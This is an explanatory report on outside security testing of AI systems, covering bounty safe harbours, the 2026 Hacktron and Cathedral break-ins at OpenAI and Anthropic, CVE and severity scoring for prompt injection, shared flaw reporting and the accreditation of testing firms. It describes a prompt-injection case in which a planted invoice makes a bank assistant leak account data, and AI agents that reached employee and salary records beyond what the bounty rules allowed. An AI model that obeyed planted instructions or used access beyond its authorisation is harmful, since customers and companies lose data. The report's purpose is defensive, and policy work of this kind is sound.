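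Google pays only finders who notify it before publishing, but it doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. Its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". Google will also publish reports that earn $10,000 or more from its main bounty, starting with those submitted in December 2026. It will publish them at least 30 days after fixing the flaw, and finders can stay anonymous. Other vendors could easily copy this, and it would give outsiders some of the evidence of conduct that the Edinburgh team lacked.

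### What a safe harbour promises

HackerOne defines a safe harbour as a provision that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A vendor that offers one authorises good-faith research within its rules and promises not to take legal action over it. In the Edinburgh sample, 67% of policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

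Anthropic's safe harbour protects researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, and Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether they have done so. The rules forbid exploiting a weakness further than is needed to prove it exists. The safe harbour covers legal action but doesn't mention account suspensions, which may matter almost as much to a researcher who depends on Claude for work. OpenAI's safe harbour is more generous in one respect because it covers research on model behaviour, although the company's public bounties pay nothing for jailbreaks.

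A vendor's promise not to sue researchers doesn't bind anyone else. If an assistant runs on another company's servers, that company can still sue, and customers might too if the researcher reads their data. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain". A researcher may therefore have to find out who runs a web page before knowing whether it is safe to test.

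A vendor can't bind prosecutors either, though its permission carries weight with them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over their losses. Testing that the owner has authorised doesn't break that rule. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The department can withdraw this policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a model for bias. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has asked the department to cover good-faith AI research explicitly.

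Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence even if it does no damage, and includes no defence for good intentions. Consent from someone entitled to give it makes the access lawful, so the bank's testers needed signatures from every company whose systems they attacked. A researcher without consent depends on the police and prosecutors deciding not to pursue the case. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who keep to certain safeguards.

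### The proposal of 2025 and what followed

In March 2025, 34 authors from security, law, machine learning and policy published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarise. The paper proposes that AI developers protect outside researchers, accept standard reports and pay bounties for a wide range of flaws, and that a central body pass reports between companies.

The paper proposes a stronger safe harbour than Anthropic's, in which a developer commits not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules of engagement. There would still be room for argument, but the developer would have to point to something the researcher did instead of relying on its own judgement of good faith. The paper includes legal wording for developers to adopt. It also recommends that finders be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer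 works on a repair. Many companies offer only an email address, which does this poorly.

Staff from the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd helped write the plan, and both companies would earn money from running more bounties. Google and Microsoft employees also took part, so the plan did not come only from people outside the AI developers.

HackerOne now offers vendors a standard safe harbour for AI research alongside its older one for security research. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts some problems that aren't vulnerabilities, as the paper proposed. It is hard to say how much the proposal caused these changes, because Anthropic was already working with HackerOne on a flaw bounty when the paper appeared, and companies had their own reasons to worry about hijacked agents.

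Other parts of the proposal have made less progress. HackerOne lists Anthropic's old disclosure programme as covered by the standard safe harbour for security research. It doesn't list the bounty that replaced it as covered by either that safe harbour or the one for AI research, though the bounty's listing includes Anthropic's own safe harbour wording. Anthropic also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but its usage policy forbids attempting them without permission. OpenAI's usage policies similarly prohibit unsolicited safety testing, but its bounty rules cover research on model behaviour and take precedence over other agreements in a conflict. That should protect researchers who follow the bounty rules, but writing the exception into the usage policies too would be safer.

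### Hacktron and OpenAI

In September 2026, Hacktron, one of the start-ups that attack with AI agents, published an account of its break-in at OpenAI. Its researchers found a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. They combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's own login system to get into employees' accounts and then an internal code repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the break-in took less than 72 hours from their first look.

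By Hacktron's account, the researchers immediately reported the initial flaw to both OpenAI and Discourse. They proved their access by proposing a harmless change to OpenAI's code, then stopped. Rai, citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, reports that they didn't explore sensitive information. OpenAI doesn't appear to dispute any of this. It thanked the researchers, fixed the flaw on its side in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500 (CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*).

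The researchers seem, though, to have gone further than the bounty's rules allowed. Under OpenAI's rules, researchers must use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise, and must stop and report as soon as a flaw exposes other people's data. Hacktron took over employees' accounts and used one to reach the repository. OpenAI may have given permission along the way, or it may have decided not to punish careful researchers who had found something important. Either would be sensible, but other firms can't safely assume they would be treated the same way.

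OpenAI said that its award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", and India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that faults in Discourse's forum software were outside the bounty. OpenAI's safe harbour could therefore cover the second half of the attack but not the first. It's unclear whether Discourse had agreed to any testing.

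The reward was small for access to OpenAI's internal code. It matches the top of the ordinary range in OpenAI's rules as of November 2025, well below the $100,000 available for exceptional findings. Hacktron probably gained more from the publicity. The same underlying flaw affects products from companies such as Slack and Meta, any of which might become a client. Hacktron is continuing similar tests at other companies, though it's unclear whether they have given permission. The Hacker News reports that several OpenAI employees were affected, while Rai reports only one.

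### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, which became public in October, ended in a dispute. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff first tried by hand for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and internal messages, and Cathedral reported the results through Anthropic's bounty.

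Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said its source code and model weights were untouched, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026).

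Cathedral is a new company that builds tools for cyber operations and sells to the US military and government, so a break-in at a famous AI developer is excellent advertising. It called the result a "wake-up call for every company in America" in its report. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to make the intrusion look small.

Anthropic has the better argument about its rules, which require researchers to avoid reading data on its systems and to go no further than necessary to prove a weakness exists. Cathedral could presumably have proved its access without opening salary records or internal messages. "Research standards" is also a vague defence, because a firm that reports through a bounty has accepted that bounty's rules. But an important missing fact is who ran the business software. If a supplier ran it, it was outside Anthropic's disclosure policy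 from the start. If Anthropic ran it, it may have been in scope even though another company wrote it.

It is harder to judge whether Cathedral overstated the risk. Criminals often get into companies through their suppliers, so the route wasn't new. The speed was more striking, but the agents may have benefited from what the human testers had learned in the previous days, so 12 hours may understate the effort. But by Anthropic's own account, the access extended to customers' details and personnel systems, which most companies would consider a serious breach even with the model weights safe.

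The accusation of incomplete disclosure should be the easiest to settle, by comparing the logs from Cathedral's agents with Anthropic's logs and the report Cathedral filed. It's unclear whether either side has offered its logs to an outside reviewer, whether Cathedral kept any of the data, whether it warned the software's makers, or whether Anthropic paid a reward.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules about other people's accounts and data, and both start-ups appear to have broken them. The vendors responded differently, perhaps because Hacktron showed more restraint once it was inside. Neither start-up could have been sure beforehand that it was protected, since the vendor judges good faith afterwards. A safer course is to report the first flaw and ask for written permission before using it to enter another system. The vendor may refuse and just fix the flaw, and the firm then loses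 the chance to show how far an attacker could have gone. Vendors could make that choice easier by basing the reward on the likely consequences of the first flaw, so that a finder doesn't have to break into anything else to earn the larger amount.

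## Flaws shared by several vendors: identifiers, severity and common reporting

Once the application vendor separates uploaded documents from account records, its customers are safe from the leak. But a rival may sell banks an assistant with the same weakness, perhaps built on the same model. The testers have never seen the rival's product, and the application vendor has no commercial reason to warn a competitor.

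People who find a flaw often report it to only one vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it. Models with similar training data or designs can also share flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on sharing such information, because a flaw in a model can expose any company that runs the model in its own applications (Axios, *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, 2025). A finder who wants to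 warn everyone still has to fill in a form for each recipient.

### How a weakness gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a shared name for a vulnerability, so that a bank, its suppliers and its security software can all refer to the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers. Many are vendors that number faults in their own products, but some are research firms, including HiddenLayer.

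The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the authority with the most suitable scope, usually the vendor, the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher authority decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, another numbering authority must assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public, the finder must use a dispute procedure instead. A vendor can therefore delay an identifier more easily before the flaw is public.

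Authorities can't reject a report solely because the product uses AI, and they don't need to wait for a fix, which matters for prompt injection. But the fault must affect security, which rules out the misstated overdraft fee. Getting past a detector normally doesn't count unless the vendor explicitly claims the product detects that specific pattern. This excludes many jailbreaks that get past a general safety filter.

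The rules for assigning identifiers to shared weaknesses are harder to apply to AI. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier. Products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality also share one if there is no secure way to use it. If there is a secure way, each product that uses the functionality insecurely gets its own identifier.

A flaw in a language model could be given one identifier for the model or one for each affected assistant. David C doubts that models will ever reliably separate instructions from data, which suggests a single identifier. But a developer can stop an assistant from opening account records while it reads a stranger's document, which suggests a separate identifier for each assistant that lacks this protection. Separate identifiers would be more useful to the banks because each could look up its own product. The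 rules also favour separate identifiers when an authority is unsure.

### A bug in the product or a behaviour of the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of the system working well. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists one vulnerability that could leak data, for which it recommends updating to version 2.0.65, and another that let attackers run commands, which was fixed in version 1.0.20. Users can check their version number to see whether they have the fixes.

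The vendor of a hosted model can change it without a visible version number, so a CVE record can't direct users to a fixed version. Cattell and colleagues report that identifiers for hosted software are rare. The CVE rules provide a special tag for products available only as hosted services, and they recommend an identifier whenever people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The bank's leak meets that test if the other banks can turn off uploads, but a silent change to a chatbot's tone does not.

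NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE identifiers. On this view, a model that follows a hostile prompt is working as designed, and the fault lies in the application that gave it too much access. An identifier for the model would add no information, because all models are open to this kind of attack. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the backdoor is specific to one file.

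This is good advice for the bank's leak, which the application vendor can fix by changing permissions, but the argument is weaker as a general rule. NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, which David C warned against because prompt injection has no equivalent fix. NVIDIA also makes AI products, so it benefits if responsibility falls on the companies that build on them. The general problem is already covered by a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which describes types of weakness instead of individual cases and added an entry for prompt injection in version 4.16 (CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024)).

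The CVE programme has been slow to settle the matter. In August 2024, its AI working group was already collecting examples to define what should be in scope (CVE Program (2024)). A later survey of the group's members on which cases deserved an identifier gave "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program (2025)). By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. Like NVIDIA, the group thought most problems arise in applications rather than models, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025). It's unclear whether the programme has adopted a final version of the playbook. Until it does, authorities have to apply the general rules case by case.

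The CVE Program's newer AI work mostly concerns the many ordinary bugs that AI finds. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies can assign CVE identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's products. They must have a person validate each finding and, if the supplier isn't a numbering authority, give it 72 hours to get an identifier elsewhere. The six-month pilot may produce better records, but it doesn't settle when a fault in an AI model should get a CVE record.

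### What a severity score measures

Most of the industry rates a vulnerability's severity separately from its identifier, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability and how much damage would follow, but not how likely an attack is.

The table scores the bank's leak with CVSS version 3.1, assuming that the planted invoice works one time in 50. This version's formula is simple enough to work through by hand. The harshest reasonable choices give a score of 7.4, which counts as high severity. The last column shows the score if the assessor changes only that row to the milder option.

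| Metric | Harsher choice | Reason for doubt | Score with milder choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Little doubt, since the stranger can send the invoice from anywhere | – |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no special skill or conditions, but it usually fails | 6.1 |
| Privileges required | None | Little doubt, since the stranger needs no account | – |
| User interaction | Required | Little doubt, since a customer has to upload the invoice | – |
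| Scope | Changed | The assistant and the account records may count as one system or two | 6.5 |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker gets sensitive data, but only one customer's | 4.7 |
| Integrity | None | The attack reads data without changing it | – |
| Availability | None | The service keeps running | – |

Each choice has a fixed number. For the harsher choices, ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84, and impact is 3.99. The formula adds the two, multiplies by 1.08 because the scope has changed, and rounds up to 7.4, which counts as high. With all three milder options, the score is 3.1, which counts as low. Two honest people could therefore rate the same leak low and high. A vendor that wants more time to fix the leak could choose the low rating, and a firm that wants to look effective could choose the high one.

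CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, replaces the scope metric with separate scores for damage to the product and to other systems. It also has a metric that can reflect an unreliable attack, but with only two settings, so an attack that works 2% of the time could score the same as one that works 60% of the time.

### Scores designed for AI

OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents. It starts with the CVSS score and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it controls and whether it keeps memories between sessions. A hijacked agent that can make payments, for example, is more dangerous than one that can only produce text. But vendors' advisories that use the score are hard to find. Microsoft rates reports about its AI products on its own severity scale, which is based mainly on what the attacker can do and whether the victim has to take part.

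Academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues wanted severity ratings to separate harm to one person from harm to society, which CVSS does not do. For example, a model that flatters its users may do little damage in a single conversation but a great deal across millions.

None of these additions would settle the argument about the bank's leak, which is over how to treat a 2% success rate and one customer's data. Assessors would also have more factors to disagree about. The other banks would learn more from a measured success rate beside the score than from extra factors. Speakers at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) made a related point about ordinary software, saying that defenders need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and can reach it in the defenders' own systems.

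### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems included forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reporting channels run by security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases of AI incidents. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

The shortest reporting form, for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd, has seven fields, while MITRE's ATLAS form has 53. Finders preferred short forms, but recipients wanted detail. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the finder accessed the model, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms have a standard field for the model's name but not for these details.

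Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine provide for public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing or coordinating reports with other organisations. Those eight include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty, but the researchers found little sign that developers share reports with rivals, so a report about one company's model may not reach the others even when a coordination policy exists.

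The survey also found that recipients wanted to know whether a finder had already published a flaw or planned to do so soon, since that affects how urgently they have to act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this.

Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed. Researchers were particularly unlikely to know about coordinators, even though coordinators have the most experience with flaws that affect several vendors.

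### One form for many recipients

The team built FLARE-AI, a free online form with public code, to connect the existing channels. It has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children?

If the user answers "yes" to the last question, the report stops and the user is directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which of four types the report is. The testers would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so the bank's leak would become a vulnerability report.

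The user then identifies the affected system and describes the flaw, its likely effects and how to reproduce it. Only six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30. The form hides questions that don't apply and links to the policies of the product the user selects. Its list of flaws comes from OWASP's rankings, and its list of harms comes from AIAAIC, one of the incident databases in the survey.

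FLARE-AI lets the user download the finished report without sending it to anyone. This suits a testing firm, which may need to show the client first. Other organisations' software can read the report, which has fields that match those in CVE records. If the user wants to send it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw, and the user chooses among them.

One possible recipient is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure between vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff at CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team review each report sent through FLARE-AI. If they think it is warranted, they contact the affected vendors and arrange disclosure. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notes that warn users. This is probably the most valuable part of the system for the bank's testers, because CERT/CC can ask the rival vendor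 whether its assistant has the same weakness, while a form can only send the report to companies that somebody has thought of.

Usage figures for FLARE-AI since its launch don't appear to be public. Before the launch, security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed the problems the researchers ran into. These tests show that people can complete the form. The team left studying whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs for later.

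Common reporting could also create more work for recipients, because one person can now send a poor report to many organisations as easily as to one. Participants in the CVE forum have already complained of duplicates, false alarms and invented findings from AI tools. Some researchers the FLARE-AI team consulted predicted a flood of reports that differed only in the wording of a prompt. They suggested using software to recognise reports with the same meaning.

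### Who decides when model behaviour is a flaw

A coordinator can't do much if the vendor denies that anything is wrong. It is easier to deny a flaw in a model's behaviour than a bug, since models are expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure, in which independent adjudicators can overrule the vendor.

The vendor first publishes a document that states what the system is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. A finder submits examples of bad output and explains how they conflict with this document. The vendor checks the evidence, then accepts or rejects the report. If the vendor rejects it, the finder can appeal to the adjudicators, who may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. A successful report would go into a public catalogue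 of flaws modelled on CVE. Software would also rerun the saved examples on later versions to check whether the flaw had returned.

Suppose the application vendor promises that its assistant will misstate the overdraft fee in at most one answer per 1,000. A customer sends in 20 wrong answers, and the vendor objects that she left out thousands of correct ones. The adjudicators could randomly sample 2,000 answers from the vendor's logs. If ten were wrong, the error rate would be about 0.5%, five times the promised limit, and the customer would win even though her sample was biased.

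Both the process and Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw depend on the vendor's documentation, which they describe as too sparse for the process in the case of one Mistral model. To fix this, they would bring any widespread use of a model into scope, even if the vendor never intended it, but they don't say how common a use must be. It's also unclear who would pay the adjudicators or make a reluctant vendor comply.

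Organisers planned to test the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, with written promises, statistical evidence and a panel to settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the event showed that such a process is feasible. However, vendors that agree to join a conference exercise are easier to work with than those fighting an embarrassing report.

The CVE programme faces a similar choice for ordinary software. At the October 2025 board meeting, some people suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make the final decision in disputes. Others preferred to publish both sides' views in the record and let users decide. Publishing both views requires no authority over the vendor, so it would be easier to start with for AI. It would help a bank that has the staff to weigh the evidence, but not a customer who wants to know whether to trust the assistant's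 answer.

### Sharing an attack before a fix exists

The main objection to wide sharing is that a report detailed enough to let someone reproduce a flaw also lets them exploit it. Project Zero refuses most early sharing partly because it has seen leaks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting details of unfixed flaws creates a target for attackers, and that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacked proper access controls.

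The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and 26% with 30.

FLARE-AI limits this risk by leaving distribution to the user. Longpre and colleagues say it doesn't store reports centrally, but their technical appendix describes functions for retrieving reports, updating their status and exporting them in bulk, which are hard to provide without storing the reports somewhere. Users reporting a serious unfixed flaw should know what the service keeps before they enter the details.

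The appendix also suggests a sensible compromise, in which developers get the full technical details and incident databases get only what is suitable for the public. For the bank's leak, the testers could send the planted invoice to the application vendor, the model vendor and CERT/CC, and send everyone else only a warning. The rival vendor can check its own assistant's permissions without seeing the invoice.

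## How testing firms are accredited and checked

Suppose the testers had spent two weeks on the bank's assistant and reported only two minor faults. The report would look much the same whether the assistant was well built or the testers weren't very good. The bank hired outsiders because it lacked the skills to attack the assistant itself, so it would struggle to judge their work.

Suppose 60% of assistants like this one have a severe flaw. A good firm finds a severe flaw in 90% of the flawed assistants, and a weak firm in 40%. After a clean report from the good firm, the chance of a severe flaw is 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%. After a clean report from the weak firm, it is 0.36 / 0.76, or about 47%, so the bank has paid to learn very little.

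A starting figure of 60% is plausible. Shadow AI Watch reports that CyberCX, a security firm in Australia and New Zealand, found at least one severe flaw in half of its AI penetration tests in 2025, compared with 26% of its web application tests. The true share could be higher if CyberCX missed any severe flaws, although its clients, like Kroll's, may not be typical.

The market is also young and growing. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), by the British government department DSIT, puts the number of AI security providers at 111, up from 66 in the department's previous study, and describes their services as less standardised than those for ordinary software. SecurityBrief's *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models* (2026) reports that in a survey of 150 senior security leaders by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, only 36% were fully satisfied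 with their current provider. Other clients' opinions are of limited help to buyers, though, because a client can be satisfied with a firm that missed serious vulnerabilities.

### CREST's three additions of 2026

CREST, the non-profit that accredits security firms, added three sets of AI requirements in 2026. Simpson (2026) announced the first two for CREST, and Tarre describes the third.

| Addition | Applications opened | What CREST assesses |
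|---|---|---|
| Domain 7, Responsible AI Use | 28 July | How the firm governs, oversees and discloses its own use of AI |
| Annex B, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | 28 July | Whether the firm keeps control of AI when it uses it in penetration tests |
| Security Testing of AI | August | Whether the firm has the expertise, methods, tools and evidence to test clients' AI systems |

Domain 7 and Annex B matter to the bank because its testers may see passwords, source code and account records. A tester who pastes these into a public chatbot to speed up the report has leaked them. In *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, Kucinic suggests asking a firm what data it gives to AI systems, where they process it, whether anyone trains models on it, and who checks the results. Kucinic is an executive at Packetlabs, one of the first firms to meet Annex B. Under its AI principles, CREST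 also expects firms to tell clients about relevant AI use, including AI inside other companies' tools.

CREST justified the additions partly with a survey. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that 69% of 62 providers in 19 countries used AI in penetration testing, 76% had increased their use of AI over the past year, and 85% expected clients to ask about it. The respondents were organisations that CREST had already accredited, according to Simpson (2026), though news reports often apply the figures to the whole industry. Even if the 62 had been a random sample, the true share using AI in penetration testing could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. More respondents had increased their use of AI than used it in penetration testing, presumably because some use it only for other work.

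CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and listing a target's services, but only 9% had AI agents testing autonomously. Annex B was therefore published before most of them had adopted autonomous testing, the riskiest of these uses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to meet Annex B: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. These firms have shown CREST that they use AI responsibly, but the bank can't infer from this that they can find a leak in an AI assistant or that they use much AI. Packetlabs, for example, says that 95% of its testing is manual.

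The August accreditation is the one the bank needs. It covers the whole system, including document search, memory, tools and any program that acts on the assistant's output, so a firm that tests only for jailbreaks shouldn't pass. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST members and non-members can both apply if they hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. It's unclear whether any firm has passed yet. Sentrium Security, a CREST member, said at the launch that it intended to apply.

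### How CREST assesses a firm

CREST relies heavily on documents to accredit testing firms. Under its *Accreditation overview*, an applicant uploads its insurance certificate, sample contracts, quality and security procedures, and policies on complaints and conflicts of interest. It also fills in a separate form for each service, which CREST uses to review its testing methods. A member of CREST's accreditation team checks the documents and forms and replies within six weeks. CREST reserves the right to audit the firm on site but doesn't promise to.

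An applicant that doesn't meet CREST's requirements has 90 days to resubmit at no extra charge. CREST's *Membership Appeals Process* (2022) describes the process as "iterative" and says CREST offers to work with applicants on the changes they need. This probably improves firms, but buyers can't tell a firm that passed easily from one that needed several rounds of help.

CREST membership lasts one year. CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process* says that members resubmit their policies annually and that CREST may reassess them fully every three years. A firm's methods for testing AI could become badly outdated between full reassessments if the annual check doesn't examine them closely.

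CREST doesn't require individual testers to hold its own qualifications. According to its *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST considers their skills, experience and any qualifications they have, and looks for a team with enough suitable people. The bank should therefore ask who will do its test, since the firm's AI specialists may be busy with another client. CREST emails its published standards to anyone who fills in a short form, so the bank can also check the firm's proposal against them.

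Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, expected the first firm to meet Annex B within a month of its launch. He thought the accreditation would be less meaningful if members took a few months longer. A month leaves time to review a firm's policies but hardly enough to watch it complete several client tests.

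### Complaints and removal

Benson argues for accreditation over voluntary pledges because CREST can enforce it through complaints and discipline. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), a client or potential client can complain about a member if the tender or contract mentioned CREST, though the client should first try to settle the matter with the firm. CREST can also start a case itself.

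CREST acknowledges a complaint within three working days. Its head of governance and legal investigates, and the chief executive oversees the work. Both the firm and the complainant must agree to the process. CREST sends the firm its initial view, considers the response and then sets actions with dates. It can ask outside experts to review its recommendations if all sides accept them. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks, but is unlikely to reach a final decision while a court case is under way.

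The most serious penalty is removal from membership. A firm can appeal to CREST's International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part. But member companies elect the council, according to CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025), so the firm's own industry chooses the people who hear its appeal.

This complaints process suits a dispute over a broken promise, such as a firm that sent unqualified staff or kept data it had agreed to delete. It is much less useful against a weak test, because the bank may never learn that the testers missed the leak. Other banks with the same assistant can't complain even if they find out, since they weren't the firm's clients. CREST also keeps its investigations confidential, so prospective clients can't look up how many complaints a firm has had, although CREST may inform third parties when it removes a member.

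### CHECK and the value of reading the reports

The British government's CHECK scheme goes further because NCSC, which runs it, sees the finished work. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) explains that British public bodies must use CHECK firms for systems that handle classified information, and that other organisations can choose to.

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) covers the company, the testing and the report. A company must name people who answer to NCSC for its service, and it must hold a certificate for its own computer security. Every test needs a qualified team leader whom the client can reach throughout.

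Under the testing section, if a client asks for a test that won't help it understand its weaknesses, the firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. This rule would be very useful for AI. For example, if the bank told a firm to test only the chat window, the firm would have to include its objection in the report, where the board could read it.

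Under the reporting rules, testers must list any restrictions the client imposed and explain any reduction in a severity rating. Their recommendations can't favour a particular vendor's products, which should restrain firms that also sell defences.

CHECK firms must submit their reports on all but the most sensitive systems to NCSC, which samples them at random. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, says that NCSC now reviews more reports, more often, after finding that too many were "tool output dumps". A team leader whose report falls short could lose CHECK status. Cradduck writes for Pen Test Partners, a testing firm, so this is an insider's account. It is also rare evidence about what accreditation achieves, because NCSC found poor work from approved firms by reading their reports.

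A reviewer reading a firm's reports can spot a finding without evidence, or a scanner's output repackaged as a report, but can't detect a leak that the testers missed. NCSC shares its verdicts only with the firm.

CHECK isn't designed for AI systems either. The standard has annexes on networks and web applications but none on AI. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) warns that NCSC hasn't assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control equipment, and tells buyers to verify such claims themselves, which is good advice for AI too. A CHECK firm would probably test the code around the bank's assistant well, but the bank would need other evidence that the firm understood the model.

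### Laboratory accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses laboratories against it and lists the tests each one may perform under its accreditation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG covers security evaluations of IT products under named NCSC procedures at particular locations. Buyers can check whether the 
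schedule includes the test they want, which is harder with a general badge for penetration testing.

Laboratory accreditation suits the repetitive part of AI testing better than the inventive part, because its precision requires a settled method. A laboratory could write a method for sending 50 known attacks to a model 1,000 times each and grading the results. It would be much harder to write one for noticing that a stranger's invoice can expose a customer's account data.

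UKAS can suspend or withdraw accreditation. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, a suspended organisation usually has three months to regain it, or up to nine in exceptional cases.

UKAS and CREST have responded differently to AI. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), by UKAS and the German accreditation body DAkkS, offers guidance to organisations that use AI in accredited work but adds no requirements, because existing rules may already apply whatever the technology. CREST wrote new rules. UKAS's approach needs less rewriting when the technology changes, but a bank can more easily hold a testing firm to a specific rule about putting client data into AI systems.

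### Exams for testers and questions for buyers

Exams can show that a person is able to break into a system, which a policy document can't. CHECK team leaders need a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. According to CREST, the title is based on a CREST exam or an equivalent that NCSC recognises. The Cyber Scheme, which runs CHECK exams, describes them as being as close to real work as exam conditions allow, and NCSC audits their quality. But according to Cradduck, a pass that is valid when a tester applies for the title covers them for three years, even if it expires during that time. A tester could therefore hold a current title without having recently demonstrated their skills.

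These exams cover ordinary systems, as does OSCP, a widely held qualification with a practical exam that Packetlabs requires of all its testers. Some courses teach penetration testing of AI systems, such as SANS Institute's *SEC536* (2026). But attending a course is weaker evidence than passing a practical exam, so the bank should ask whether a tester's AI qualification involved breaking into a working system or only answering questions about it.

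OWASP publishes criteria for choosing an AI red teaming provider, which warn buyers against offers limited to jailbreaks. It doesn't examine or certify providers, so buyers have to judge them on their own. The criteria are free, and buyers can apply them to their own systems, but doing so takes expertise that a buyer such as a bank may lack. Without it, a buyer may mistake a salesperson's fluent answers for evidence of the firm's skill.

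The bank will learn more by asking for evidence of past work. *Assessment and Certification*, part of a draft security standard for language-model applications, calls for reports that list passed tests as well as failed ones and include exclusions, work papers and scripts that reproduce the problems. A report like this, with the client's name removed, would at least show the bank how thoroughly the testers looked. The bank could also give two candidate firms the same small application for a day and compare what they find.

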